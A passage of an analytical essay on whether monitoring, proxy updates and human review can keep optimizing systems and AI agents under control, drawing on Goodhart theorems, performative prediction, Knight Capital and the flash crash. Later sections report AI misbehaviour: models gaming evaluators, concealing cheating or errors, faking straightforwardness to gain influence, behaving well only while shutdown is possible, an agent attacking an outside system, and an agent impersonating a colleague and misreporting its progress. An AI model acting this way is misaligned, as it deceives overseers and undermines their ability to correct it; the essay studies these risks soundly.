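Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem is that optimizing a fixed proxy eventually lowers the target value below any level u, however low, provided that some attribute omitted from the proxy can fall far enough. The theorem requires that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Formally, for every u, the set of states that satisfy the resource limit and have a target value of at least u must be compact (closed and bounded). The result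 holds for every optimization method, but it does not specify how long the decline takes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that people can avoid the loss by updating the proxy often enough.

Neth objects that the result depends heavily on the condition about low attributes. In his example with two attributes, x and y, the target is x + y, the proxy is x, and the limit is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. If neither attribute can fall below zero, maximizing x leads to a target value of about 4.25. That is a loss for someone who starts at (3, 3) but a small gain for someone who starts at (2, 2). If y could fall to −10, the same optimization would lead to a target value of about −5.7, and lowering y by those extra 10 points would raise x by less than 0.1. The floor under y protects people here. Real institutions sometimes have such floors, for example a law that sets a minimum level of service whatever the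 software recommends.

Neth also points out that the theorem excludes any target with a limit on how bad things can get, which seems too strict. He proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which requires that some omitted attribute is above its minimum today and that every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today. Under this condition, full optimization leaves people worse off than they started, even if the possible harm is limited.

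That condition is sufficient but not necessary. The recommender that starts at (1, 1, 7, 7) does not meet it, because a state with no diversity could still have a target value of 17.3 if the other three attributes were equal. Optimizing the proxy still lowers the target value from 16 to 14.1.

Neth notes that the model does not directly describe proxies that only correlate with the target, such as the hospital's predicted cost. It also leaves out proxies that include every attribute but weight them wrongly, which Cross and colleagues show can still be harmful. In their example, a restaurant's software optimizes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but it may weight them so that it serves as many meals as possible and gives up satisfaction entirely.

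### How much information a safe objective needs

If omissions are dangerous, designers could try to describe what they want in more detail. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much detail that description would need if a highly capable agent optimized it.

In Marklund and colleagues' model, a designer has preferences over outcomes and gives an agent an objective that only approximates them. The agent learns how the world works and chooses the course of action that scores best on that objective. The researchers compare the result with two baselines. The first is the value of acting with no knowledge of the world or the designer's preferences. Such behavior is useless but mostly harmless, like that of an untrained robot that falls over and can't get up. The second is the value of competently pursuing an objective unrelated to the designer's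 preferences. They expect this to be much worse, since a capable agent could rearrange the world to suit that objective. They call a result catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold set between the two baselines.

Their theorem gives a minimum for the information that the objective must contain about the designer's preferences if the result is to stay above the threshold:

information ≥ (1/a) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

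Here a is the greatest chance, averaged over the ways the world might be, that a capable agent has of bringing about any one outcome. V† is the threshold, and V̄ and σ̄ are the mean and standard deviation of the result when the agent pursues an unrelated objective. D(x ‖ y) is the KL divergence between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities x and y.

A simplified case shows where the formula comes from. Suppose one outcome in 1,000 is safe and only one in a million is attainable, but the designer doesn't know which outcomes are attainable. The agent takes the attainable outcome with the highest score. To be safe in general, the objective must give a safe outcome the highest score in each of the million sets that might be the attainable one. With a threshold of 0.5, D is about 4 bits, so a million sets require an objective of at least 4 million bits.

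That is only half a megabyte, which a designer could easily supply. The limit becomes prohibitive only with much more extreme numbers, which Marklund and colleagues argue real agents would involve. For an agent that maintains a company's software, an outcome is the entire future record of requests, data and logs. They suggest that describing one such outcome might take terabytes, and that a sufficient plan might have to cover millions or billions of them. These figures are illustrative, not measured, so the theorem supports their conclusion only if the figures are roughly right.

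The assumption of independent rewards is probably the most doubtful part. In the basic theorem, learning that one outcome is good provides no information about any other outcome. But people tend to judge similar outcomes alike, so someone who objects to a blackout on Monday will object to one on Tuesday. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of similar outcomes with the same value, and they argue that the amount of information required would still be enormous if similar outcomes are attainable in the same circumstances. A critic can reply that some groups of safe outcomes are very broad. If a capable agent could nearly always reach at least one outcome in such a group, then *a* would be close to 1 and most of that information would no longer be needed.

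The theorem also assumes that the designer sets the objective once and that the objective rewards only outcomes. It does not cover a system trained to imitate people, or one whose objective rules out certain actions regardless of their results. Such restrictions make very capable AI less useful, because a major reason to want it is to achieve results that people don't know how to achieve themselves.

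A second result in the same paper helps to explain why weak optimization might be useful. Marklund and colleagues limit the agent by penalizing it for moving too far from uninformed behaviour. They prove that even with a tiny amount of information about the designer's preferences, optimizing some proxy to some positive degree does better than acting without information. This requires only that some uninformed courses of action can turn out better than others. So a poor proxy can be valuable to a constrained system even if it would be disastrous for an unconstrained one, which is close to what is required for premise 2.

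The proof doesn't identify the right level of optimization, though. *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that nobody can locate in advance the point where optimization becomes dangerous. If so, knowing that a safe level exists has limited practical use.

### Are catastrophic proxies likely?

Some of these theorems show only that disaster is possible, not that it is inevitable. Cross and colleagues prove that for any required level of agreement with human values, short of a perfect match, some proxy meets the requirement and is still catastrophic under unlimited optimization. They construct such a proxy by taking the true values and adding a narrow spike at the worst possible outcome. The spike is so thin that a test on sampled outcomes would almost never find it, but a strong enough optimizer would.

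They acknowledge that this proxy is not a natural one and that other proxies which pass the test may be harmless. Their theorem does not estimate how often training would produce a harmful proxy, because their model does not include which proxies training tends to produce.

If a proxy is never off by more than ε for any outcome, maximizing it loses at most 2ε of true value, because at worst the proxy overrates the chosen outcome by ε and underrates the best one by ε. Severe failure therefore requires a large error somewhere, but an error can look small and still be large enough. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a system that must pass through an unpleasant step to reach a large but rare reward. If the proxy gives the step even a twentieth of the reward's value, the system can score higher on the proxy by staying on the step forever,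 which is the worst thing it could do by the true measure.

Another objection is that real systems may not maximize anything. Marklund and colleagues note that companies often stop training early and then deploy the model with fixed parameters, so it does not explicitly optimize an objective while people use it. *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that training never produces a model that exactly satisfies its objective, because the model can represent only some solutions, the data are finite, and the search for the best parameters is imperfect.

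This objection weakens any argument that goes directly from a theorem about perfect maximizers to a prediction about a particular product. Optimization strength still matters, because it depends on how far the system moves outcomes, not on whether it has an explicit goal. For example, a model with fixed parameters can still generate 1,000 plans and carry out the one with the best score. *Take Goodhart Seriously* treats imperfect training as a further reason for concern, because it adds a second gap between what developers want and what the system does. The objection does show that people need to measure how strongly a deployed system optimizes, since they cannot infer this from the fact that training used an objective.

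### Feed ranking

Social media feeds are a difficult case for premise 2. A feed ranks posts by a proxy, such as predicted clicks or viewing time, so it is a proxy-driven decision system like the hospital's software, but it optimizes its proxy much more strongly. If a feed picks each post from 1,000 candidates, the divergence is 5.9 per post, compared with at most 0.7 for a decision to approve or deny a loan. Divergences add up across separate choices, so 100 posts a day would come to about 590.

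Feeds are also vulnerable to all four kinds of Goodhart failure. Among thousands of posts, the highest score will partly reflect error, and some posts will be unlike anything the model learned from. *Take Goodhart Seriously* uses recommenders as its standard example of a causal problem, in which a system's suggestions change the behaviour it predicts. People who want attention can also write posts to suit the ranking.

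Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call content recommendation perhaps the clearest demonstration of harm from a mismatch between what designers can specify and what they want. They think the gap between engagement and values such as truthfulness and time well spent contributes to clickbait, misinformation, addiction and polarization. But they cite this as background and do not measure it, and people shared misleading and divisive stories before feeds ranked them. Their paper is therefore better evidence for how the harm could arise than for how large it is.

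An outcome audit could separate the two causes. Auditors could show some users a chronological feed, which involves almost no search, and others the ranked one, and ask both groups which posts they were glad to have seen. If stronger ranking is the cause, the difference in satisfaction should grow as the ranked feed draws on more candidate posts. But a survey of individual users would miss effects on the community, such as polarization, which may also affect people who never use the service.

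The four-attribute model suggests that a company that responds by improving its proxy can turn a loss into a gain. The target value again starts at 16, and fully optimizing revenue alone lowers it to 10. If the proxy also includes engagement quality, the target value ends at 14.1, and if it includes diversity as well, it ends at 17.3. Even then, community well-being, the hardest attribute to measure, ends at zero, and a company that judged its changes by the other three attributes would consider them successful without noticing this.

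If feeds do the kind of harm that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe, premise 2 is wrong because not all of today's decision systems are weak optimizers. Its defenders could restrict it to systems that choose among a few options for each person, such as those for loan approvals and hospital enrolment. That version is more plausible, but it would no longer separate all of today's systems from advanced AI. Institutions would already have to supervise strong optimization of a proxy, and the usual remedies suit feeds poorly. A user can report a post that breaks the rules, but there is no single decision to appeal when thousands of acceptable posts gradually crowd out what the user would have valued more.

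## How fast harm spreads compared with correction

A feed's effects are gradual, which seems to leave people plenty of time to correct them. Gradual effects are also hard to notice, so people may not know there is anything to correct. People use the phrase "slow feedback" both for having time to correct a problem and for being slow to notice it, although the two have opposite implications for premise 2.

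Slow feedback can mean that a system's effects take a long time to reach the world and the system's own later decisions. When hospital software passes over a patient this year, the missed care may not affect bills until next year, and those bills don't affect the model until someone retrains it. This delay gives overseers time to step in before one mistake leads to another. Slow feedback can also mean that people learn of harm late. A hospital may wait 90 days to learn whether a patient was readmitted, for example, and the harm continues in the meantime. Premise 2 compares how fast a system's effects spread with how long correction takes, so a slow system doesn't satisfy it if the overseers are even slower.

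### Harm before repair

A simple formula combines these quantities:

harm before repair = r × T + I

Here r is the harm per unit of time, T is the correction time, and I is the irreversible harm. To avoid double counting, r includes only reversible harm, such as money wrongly taken.

Robodebt collected about A$751 million over roughly 52 months, or A$14 million a month. Terry Carney's first tribunal ruling against the scheme came about 20 months after it began. If the government had stopped it then, it would have collected about A$290 million at the average rate, roughly A$460 million less than it did. This estimate is rough because collections varied from month to month. Refunds can cancel most of the r × T term, but they can't undo the deaths, which count under I.

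The formula assumes that harm occurs at a steady rate. If the rate grows, for instance because more institutions adopt the same faulty software, the same delay leads to far more harm. When the rate doubles every d days, the total harm is r × (2^(T/d) − 1) × d/ln 2, where r is the initial rate. The table uses an initial rate of one unit of harm per day.

| Growth in the rate of harm | Total harm if correction takes 30 days | Total harm if correction takes 15 days |
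|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 15 |
| Doubles every 10 days | 101 | 26 |
| Doubles every 3 days | 4,428 | 134 |

With steady harm, halving the correction time halves the damage. When harm doubles every three days, the same improvement prevents 97% of it.

Faster correction doesn't help with a single irreversible act, such as a fatal dose, because the harm is complete before anyone can respond. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) similarly argues that emergency switches and rollbacks may be useless once an AI agent has done something irreversible. People have to prevent such acts.

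### Changing the proxy in time

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell have a theorem about a fixed proxy, but they also have a much more hopeful result for cases where people can replace the proxy at regular intervals. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that designers have typically been able to fix unwanted behaviour by modifying the objective.

At each update in the interval model, people observe the state of the world and either switch the system off, keep its proxy or give it a new one. They build the proxy from the attributes with the highest *sensitivity*, which is roughly how much the target would gain if the system used a little more of its limited resources on that attribute. Formally, the sensitivity of attribute i is (∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ), where sᵢ is the amount of the attribute, U is the target value and C measures resource use. The proxy gives the chosen attributes the same value that people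 do and treats the others as fixed at their current levels.

The content recommender described earlier shows why this produces gains. In that example, an attribute's sensitivity is 1/(2sᵢ). At the starting point of (1, 1, 7, 7), sensitivity is 0.5 for revenue and engagement quality and 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so giving up some diversity and well-being for more revenue and engagement quality is worthwhile until all four are equal.

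The guarantee requires the system to be *efficient*, reducing an omitted attribute only to raise the proxy. A wasteful system could destroy diversity without adding any revenue, and the only sure way to avoid a loss would be to switch it off immediately. People must also be able to see the current state, know which attributes matter most, and change the proxy without the system hindering them. Finally, the system must not move too far between updates. If its speed stays below ε and people update the proxy every δ days, it moves less than ε × δ between updates, and that distance must be short enough to keep it within a region where improving the proxy still improves the target.

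If we measure distance in the space of the four attributes, the recommender reaches the best state after moving 6.4 units along the path in the earlier table. After 12.9 units, the target value has returned to its starting level of 16, and after 14.3 units, no diversity or well-being remains.

Suppose the system moves 0.1 units a day and people update its proxy every 30 days. It moves 3 units in the first month, which raises the target value from 16 to 18.8, and another 3 in the second, which raises the value to almost 20. A system ten times as fast would cover the whole path in about two weeks, and the target value would be 14.1 at the end of the first month. People would have to update its proxy every three days to do as well as with the slower system.

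The safe distance also shrinks as conditions improve. After two months the slower system is at about (4.8, 4.8, 5.2, 5.2), and moving more than 0.9 units further in the same direction would lower the target value. A third month with the same proxy would bring it down to 19.3. The monthly schedule is no longer frequent enough, even though the system hasn't sped up. Since the theorem has to cover every efficient path, the distance it guarantees may be even shorter than the safe distance on this path.

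Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell interpret the limit as a requirement that the system not change the world too quickly relative to the time people take to react. This is close to a mathematical version of premise 2 and supports its emphasis on relative speed. But the model assumes that people see the whole state at every update, including community well-being. If their information is three months old, they are responding to a state that the system has had three more months to change. A real institution would therefore have to add the delay in its information to the interval between updates.

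### When retraining changes the data

Institutions more often correct a model by retraining it on recent data than by giving it a new proxy. Retraining can cause problems when the model has changed that data. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) give the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges the borrower a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They call a prediction *performative* when it influences the outcome it is meant to predict.

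Suppose the bank retrains its model every month and borrowers respond to each new version. If a small change in the model causes only a small change in the borrowers' data, each retraining makes a smaller adjustment than the one before, and the model stabilizes. If borrowers respond strongly, each retraining can make another equally large adjustment necessary, and the model may never stabilize.

Three quantities determine whether the model is sure to settle:

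- *Sensitivity*, ε, is the most the data can shift for each unit of change in the model's parameters.
- *Strong convexity*, γ, describes how steeply the model's error rises as its parameters move away from the best fit. A high value means that the data identify the best model clearly.
- *Smoothness*, β, limits how much a shift in the data can change the slope of the error, and so the adjustment that retraining makes. A smoother error has a lower β.

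Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles on a single stable model if ε < γ/β. Each round multiplies the remaining distance to that model by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is 0.5, ten monthly rounds reduce the distance to a thousandth. If it is 0.9, the same reduction can take 66 rounds, or five and a half years. Above the threshold, retraining may still settle but is not guaranteed to, and Perdomo and colleagues construct cases where it does not.

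In one of their examples, a model predicts a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least one half and 1 whenever it is lower. Retraining therefore makes the prediction alternate between 1 and 0 forever. A traffic forecast would behave this way if every driver avoided the roads forecast to be busy and took those forecast to be clear. Retraining more often would only make the forecast alternate more often, so correcting errors faster doesn't help if each correction causes the next error.

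Perdomo and colleagues also simulated a lender using real credit data on 18,357 people. Applicants could alter three of ten features, such as their number of open credit lines, to look more creditworthy. Retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants altered these features only slightly in response to the model, but failed to settle when they altered them a lot. The researchers chose the rule for how applicants would respond, so the simulation illustrates the theorem but doesn't show how strongly actual borrowers respond to a model.

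Real data also change for reasons unrelated to the model. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that retraining can then converge even when the data are more sensitive to the model. If outside causes always account for at least half of the data, for example, the sensitivity threshold doubles. But large outside changes can move the stable model, so retraining may have to continue to keep up with it. The theorem also generally doesn't cover the largest AI models, because their error functions are generally not strongly convex. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that convergence is not guaranteed if any of the three conditions fails.

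Retraining can settle on a bad model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a case where, if the sensitivity is more than half of γ/β, the only stable model is the worst available once its effect on the data is included. Retraining converges when the sensitivity is below γ/β, so in this case it reliably leads to the worst model when the sensitivity is between half of γ/β and γ/β. A drift monitor would raise no alarm in that range, because the predictions fit the data that the model produces.

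### How much people can review

Retraining won't reveal a poor proxy, so someone has to examine the decisions. At six minutes per decision, reviewing 2,000 a day takes 200 hours of work, or 25 full-time reviewers, and reviewing two million a day takes 25,000 reviewers.

*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) states the general limit as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items to review, L is the time each one needs and C is the reviewers' total time. When the workload exceeds C, reviewers must skip some items or hurry through them. Naito cites evidence from patent offices that hurrying lowers quality. When a promotion leaves examiners less time for each application, they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid.

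Hiring more reviewers only postpones the problem if the workload keeps growing. At 30% growth a year, doubling their number delays it by about 2.6 years (ln 2 ÷ ln 1.3). Naito's model is theoretical and applies to fields where anyone can submit work, such as patents. In December 2025 the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as in the previous month. Reviewers at a hospital where the caseload determines the number of decisions may have no trouble keeping up.

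AI systems with nearly the same accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. At two million decisions a day and six minutes per review, the first would need 9,800 reviewers and the second 7,400.

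Reviewing a random sample takes far fewer people. If reviewers check one decision in 1,000, 25 people can again cover two million decisions a day. The chance that the sample includes at least one instance of an error repeated n times is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 63% for an error repeated 1,000 times, 95% for one repeated 3,000 times, and 0.1% for a single act. These figures assume that reviewers recognize every error they see. If they recognize only half, the chance of catching the error repeated 1,000 times falls to 39%.

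Sampling therefore suits recurring errors that people can reverse. If a bank's reviewers find one wrongly blocked payment, they can search the records for others like it and release them all. On average, an error will have occurred about 1,000 times by the time it first appears in the sample, which is acceptable for blocked payments but not for fatal doses.

An institution can instead reserve its reviewers for the most dangerous decisions and check all of those in advance. This works if it can identify them. If it classifies an irreversible act as routine, that act again has a one-in-a-thousand chance of review. Even when the institution selects the right decisions, there can be too many for its reviewers to check. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) lists oversight that becomes saturated faster than people can intervene among the failures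 that concern AI safety researchers.

### Knight Capital

Automated trading is a good test of premise 2 because losses can accumulate much faster than people can review trades. Knight Capital was a US brokerage involved in about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012, its software made unwanted trades over about 45 minutes that cost it more than $460 million, according to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

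The software divided customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. Knight was installing new code on eight servers, and a technician missed one. That server still contained an old function Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function was supposed to stop sending orders when a counter showed the customer's order was complete, but Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the function. The signal meant to activate the new code instead activated the old function, which kept sending orders. It made 4 million trades in 154 stocks in response to 212 customer orders.

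This was a software fault, with no proxy gap and no strong optimization, so it shows what speed can do by itself.

Knight's system sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but nobody had designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Senior employees noticed large positions building up at the opening, but their monitoring tool relied entirely on people to spot a problem, did not display the limits for each account, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Staff looked for the fault while the system was still trading, and at one point removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which activated the old function on those servers too.

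The account where the trades accumulated had a limit of $2 million, but nothing enforced it automatically. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, so at the average pace the account would have exceeded its limit in about a second. Knight lost an average of $10 million a minute, or about $60 million in the six minutes that a reviewer in the earlier example spends on one decision.

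The amount Knight lost in less than an hour was broadly similar to the amount Robodebt collected over more than four years, so neither a slow system nor a quick response is enough by itself to keep harm small.

An SEC rule already required brokers to use automatic controls that block orders beyond preset limits before they reach the market, and the SEC found that Knight had violated it. Knight had also missed a chance to improve its controls after October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million because one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data. It responded with changes meant only to prevent that particular mistake.

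### The flash crash and automatic halts

Two years before Knight's loss, an automatic halt helped stop a sudden market-wide fall. On 6 May 2010, US share indices that were already down more than 4% fell another 5–6% within minutes and then recovered almost as quickly, according to *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, a report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by a CFTC commissioner, describes how one firm shocked an already nervous market by using a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth over $4 billion.

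The blog Misunderstood Finance (2010) reprints the official report's lessons. One is that automatic selling can cause extreme price movements, especially if the program ignores the price. Another is that high trading volume doesn't reliably indicate liquidity, the ability to trade without moving the price much. Volume is a proxy for liquidity, and it can be least reliable when the market is volatile.

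At 2:45:28 p.m., the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's system automatically paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. The price had just dropped 12.75 points in about half a second, according to Duffy's (2010) testimony to the US Senate. In the three minutes after the pause, the price rose more than 40 points. Selling pressure eased and buying interest increased during the pause, according to the official finding quoted in Mother Jones (2010). Nobody could have investigated the cause in five seconds, but the pause gave trading programs time to reset. The market might have recovered without the pause, though the timing suggests that it helped.

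Other pauses made things worse that day. Many trading firms had their own rules for withdrawing from the market, and when a lot of them withdrew at once, too few buyers were left. Some shares traded at placeholder prices that nobody had expected to use. Stopping a system can therefore do harm, particularly when others depend on it. The existing halts for the whole market didn't help because the fall wasn't large enough to trigger them. Exchanges later cancelled only the trades that were more than 60% away from a reference price.

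Regulators and exchanges then spent years adjusting the limits. In June 2010 they introduced a five-minute pause for any share in the S&P 500 whose price moved 10% within five minutes. Moise (2023) reports that this rule caused too many halts in large companies' shares, some of them triggered by erroneous trades. The rule's replacement, which began in 2013, blocks trades outside a price band but lets trading within it continue.

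Trading across the whole market now halts, normally for 15 minutes, when the S&P 500 falls 7%, according to JD Supra. This happened four times in March 2020, according to the MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that prices were more volatile immediately after trading resumed, but that the halts encouraged people to buy the shares that had fallen most. It concluded that the halts helped stabilize the market.

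### What trading implies for the argument

Knight's failure supports premise 2. The company's experienced staff noticed the problem quickly and had a financial incentive to stop it, but they couldn't act fast enough. Because that incentive didn't prevent the loss, the case also counts against the suggestion that market pressure explains why the remedies work.

The automatic halts, however, show that slow effects aren't strictly necessary. The loss can exceed an enforced limit only by what the system loses while it is stopping. People still decide slowly where to set the limit, but they do it in advance, and a machine does the part that has to be fast. This is a problem for premise 4, because in trading the halts did replace the time that people had lost.

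Trading may also be a problem for the conclusion, depending on what counts as monitoring and human review. None of the four remedies stops a system automatically. If the conclusion is only about those four, trading supports it, because a fast system needed something more. If monitoring includes automatic limits that people set and revise, trading shows that monitoring can work for a fast system. The broader reading is fairer, since few people who expect to keep advanced AI under control propose to rely on human reviewers alone, and automated monitors for AI agents extend the idea of automatic limits.

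But the halts work partly because prices and positions can be measured immediately and are closely related to the harm. It also helps that a few minutes without trading usually does little damage and that money can compensate for most losses. Knight's software, moreover, could not look for a way around a limit. A limit is itself a proxy for danger, as the halts triggered by erroneous trades showed, and a system that searched for profitable actions just inside it could make it a less reliable one, as optimization can with any proxy.

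## Whether capable autonomous systems remove both conditions

Unlike Knight's software, the systems in premise 3 could look for ways around the limits people set. According to the premise, more capable autonomous systems will optimize strongly and affect the world faster than people can correct them, so neither condition in premise 2 will still hold. This argument began as a prediction about systems that didn't exist yet. The work AI agents have since done, and the problems they have caused, now provide enough evidence to test parts of it.

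### Proxies that people can no longer fix

The best-known version of the prediction is Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019). In Christiano's example, a campaigner who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Trial and error isn't enough to help Bob decide whether electing Alice would lead to the kind of society he wants, because no quick measurement shows whether the help succeeded. Machine learning makes trial and error much more powerful, so Christiano expects it to advance easily measured goals far more than goals that are hard to measure.

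Institutions will try to use this power by having AI pursue proxies for what they want. A police force might have AI reduce complaints and raise the public's reported sense of security. Christiano expects that such a system would eventually do this by hiding police failures and suppressing complaints.

For a while people cope by noticing problems, improving the proxies and restricting the worst abuses, much as people in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model update a proxy at regular intervals. But as the systems grow more complex, people can no longer work out what has gone wrong. They then hand the repairs to AI, which also learns by trial and error from something measurable, such as whether officials approve of the fix. Eventually, large repairs meet resistance from the many systems whose scores they would lower.

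Christiano calls this story a "slow-rolling catastrophe", and nothing in it has to happen quickly. Premise 3 could become true either because harm builds up faster or because correction takes longer, and this story is about slower correction. An institution that prepared only for sudden harm could miss a catastrophe of this kind.

### Problems that training hides

Correction can also fail earlier, while people are still trying to find out whether anything is wrong. John Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) describes a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The easy way to do this is to stop the software from reporting errors, which improves the dashboard but leaves customers with the same problems.

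Wentworth argues that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models, creates the same incentive. People rate a model's outputs, and training makes highly rated outputs more common. This removes errors that the raters notice and favours those they systematically overlook. Selecting for high ratings is enough to cause this, so the model doesn't have to be clever.

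Suppose a model makes 100 errors in every 1,000 answers and raters can recognize 80 of them. Training removes nine tenths of the recognizable errors but doubles the others, from 20 to 40. The raters now count 8 errors, a fall of 90%, while the true number has fallen by only 52%, to 48. The model is better, but the raters now see only 17% of its errors, down from 80%, so they are less likely to notice further problems. Some experiments have found a related effect. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports that penalties for cheating can teach models to conceal it.

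People may also not know what to look for. In another of Wentworth's examples, an AI designs a cheap fusion generator that works as advertised, and nobody thinks to ask whether it could easily be turned into a bomb. In a real case, ordinary testing missed the harm from leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly. A laboratory test would have had to run for decades at a large scale to reveal the damage.

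Wentworth considers the objection that organizations have always given people reasons to hide problems, yet humanity has survived. He answers that the problems often come out only after a disaster, and that with twentieth-century technology, it was hard for any disaster to kill everyone. This is reasonable, but it changes the argument. Hidden problems then count against premise 1 as much as they support premise 3, and advanced AI differs mainly in how bad the worst outcome could be. Wentworth also doesn't estimate how often iteration will fail. He advises safety researchers to concentrate on cases where it does, because people will probably survive the others.

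### A condition that premise 2 leaves out

Premise 2 names weak optimization and slow effects, but today's remedies also benefit from a third condition, which is that the system does not model the people who oversee it or react to them. This condition can fail even when the other two hold, as it did in the Volkswagen emissions scandal. The engine software did no powerful search, and its harm built up over years, but it switched on the full emission controls only when it detected a laboratory test, so the cars passed. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that rule, and the concern about advanced AI is that a system could arrive at such a rule by itself.

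Holden Karnofsky's *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* explains how developers could lose the ability to tell whether a correction worked. Suppose they catch a model deceiving people, change its training and then see less deception. The model may have become more honest, better at deceiving, or better at judging when it would get caught, and the test results could look the same in all three cases. Karnofsky adds that the third outcome could still be useful if audits were common enough, because the model would then behave well most of the time. But a model might also behave well only while people can shut it down, and nobody can run a clean test of what it would do once they can't.

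The second part of Christiano's essay suggests one way training could produce such a system. A model that wanted influence, for whatever purpose, would have a reason to score well in training, because scoring well would get it deployed. If developers favour models that seem straightforward, seeming straightforward becomes the best way to gain influence. Christiano doesn't know how often this would happen, and notes that gradual training might instil the intended behaviour before a model was sophisticated enough to pretend.

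A milder route, *reward hacking*, does not require the system to have long-term goals. It means scoring well on the measure used in training or testing in ways the designers did not intend. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey, describes how a model and its evaluator can adapt to each other during training until they share blind spots, and the model learns to game the evaluator.

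### Objections to Christiano's account

One objection is that a strong optimizer with a bad proxy can produce results too absurd to do harm. *Critiquing “What failure looks like”* gives the example of George Dantzig, who used the powerful optimization method he had invented in the 1940s to plan his own diet. The computer's first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts, he gave up and ate a common-sense diet.

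But Dantzig could judge a diet by reading it. Christiano explains in the comments on his own essay that he means failures that still look fine to the people judging them, and that people could recognize only by understanding facts too complicated for them. The dispute is therefore partly about how many important decisions will have results that people can judge as easily as Dantzig could judge a diet.

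Carl Shulman, another commenter, doubts that partial human control would last. He argues that people with fairly trustworthy AI would use it to build better AI and to undo harms such as feeds that maximize clicks, while people who had already lost the power to do that would soon lose the rest of their control. Christiano accepts that this stage could be short, perhaps around a year. In his median outcome, people solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe, so his essay describes what failure would look like without predicting that it is likely.

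Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, asks why people couldn't simply reverse course, and finds the original essay thin on this point. He suggests five mechanisms:

- Companies and governments that give up the AI fall behind those that keep it.
- People who profit from the AI influence its regulators.
- It is unclear whether anything is wrong, because for a while most people are better off.
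- Society comes to depend on the systems and can't function without them.
- The systems themselves oppose repairs.

Clarke thinks the first three would delay correction and the last two could make the situation permanent. Rohin Shah, a researcher who replied to the post, also gave the last two the most weight. Delays like those from the first three are familiar in ordinary institutions, and Robodebt shows that they can happen without advanced AI. The distinctive part of premise 3 rests on dependence and opposition, and opposition would require the reactive kind of system that premise 2 leaves out.

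Shah also questioned whether AI would be harder to understand than the people it replaced, because researchers can inspect a model's internal workings more easily than a brain's. Another commenter replied that it is easier to understand why an editor put a story on the front page than why Facebook's algorithm showed someone a post, especially because one can ask the editor. Shah accepted that a single AI system replacing a whole institution would probably be harder to understand than the institution, but expected AI to replace individuals first.

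### How far agents search and how long they run

A single loan decision has an optimization strength of at most 0.7, measured by KL divergence, but an agent makes a long series of choices whose divergences add up. In one run that Anthropic investigated this year, its model Claude Opus 4.7 took more than 1,800 actions before it discovered the outside system that it went on to attack. If each action were a choice between just two equally likely options, 1,800 actions would allow a divergence of up to 1,800 × ln 2, or about 1,250.

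That figure is only an upper limit on how strongly the agent optimized, because most actions in a run are routine. It still shows that the narrower version of premise 2, which covers only systems that choose among a few options for each person, can't be extended to agents.

Agents also work for longer without help. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an estimate that the length of tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Length here means how long the task takes a person, but agents themselves can also run for many hours. The runs that Anthropic investigated each involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, with no human turns in between.

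A long run gives an early mistake time to spread. The same paper examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents and traced each failure to its origin. The first error typically came about a fifth of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error appeared before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error.

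In one example, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner for a file location. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent its remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent to an earlier state would not have changed the account's name back. Across the whole sample, restoring an earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In the other 60, the agent would often have followed the same faulty plan again.

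These figures are limited because an AI model did the annotation and the sample contains only failed runs. The sample leaves out every run in which an agent noticed its mistake and recovered, so the study can't show how often agents correct themselves. It does show that agents can detect a problem without repairing it, as the officials who ran Robodebt did.

### Cheating in current models

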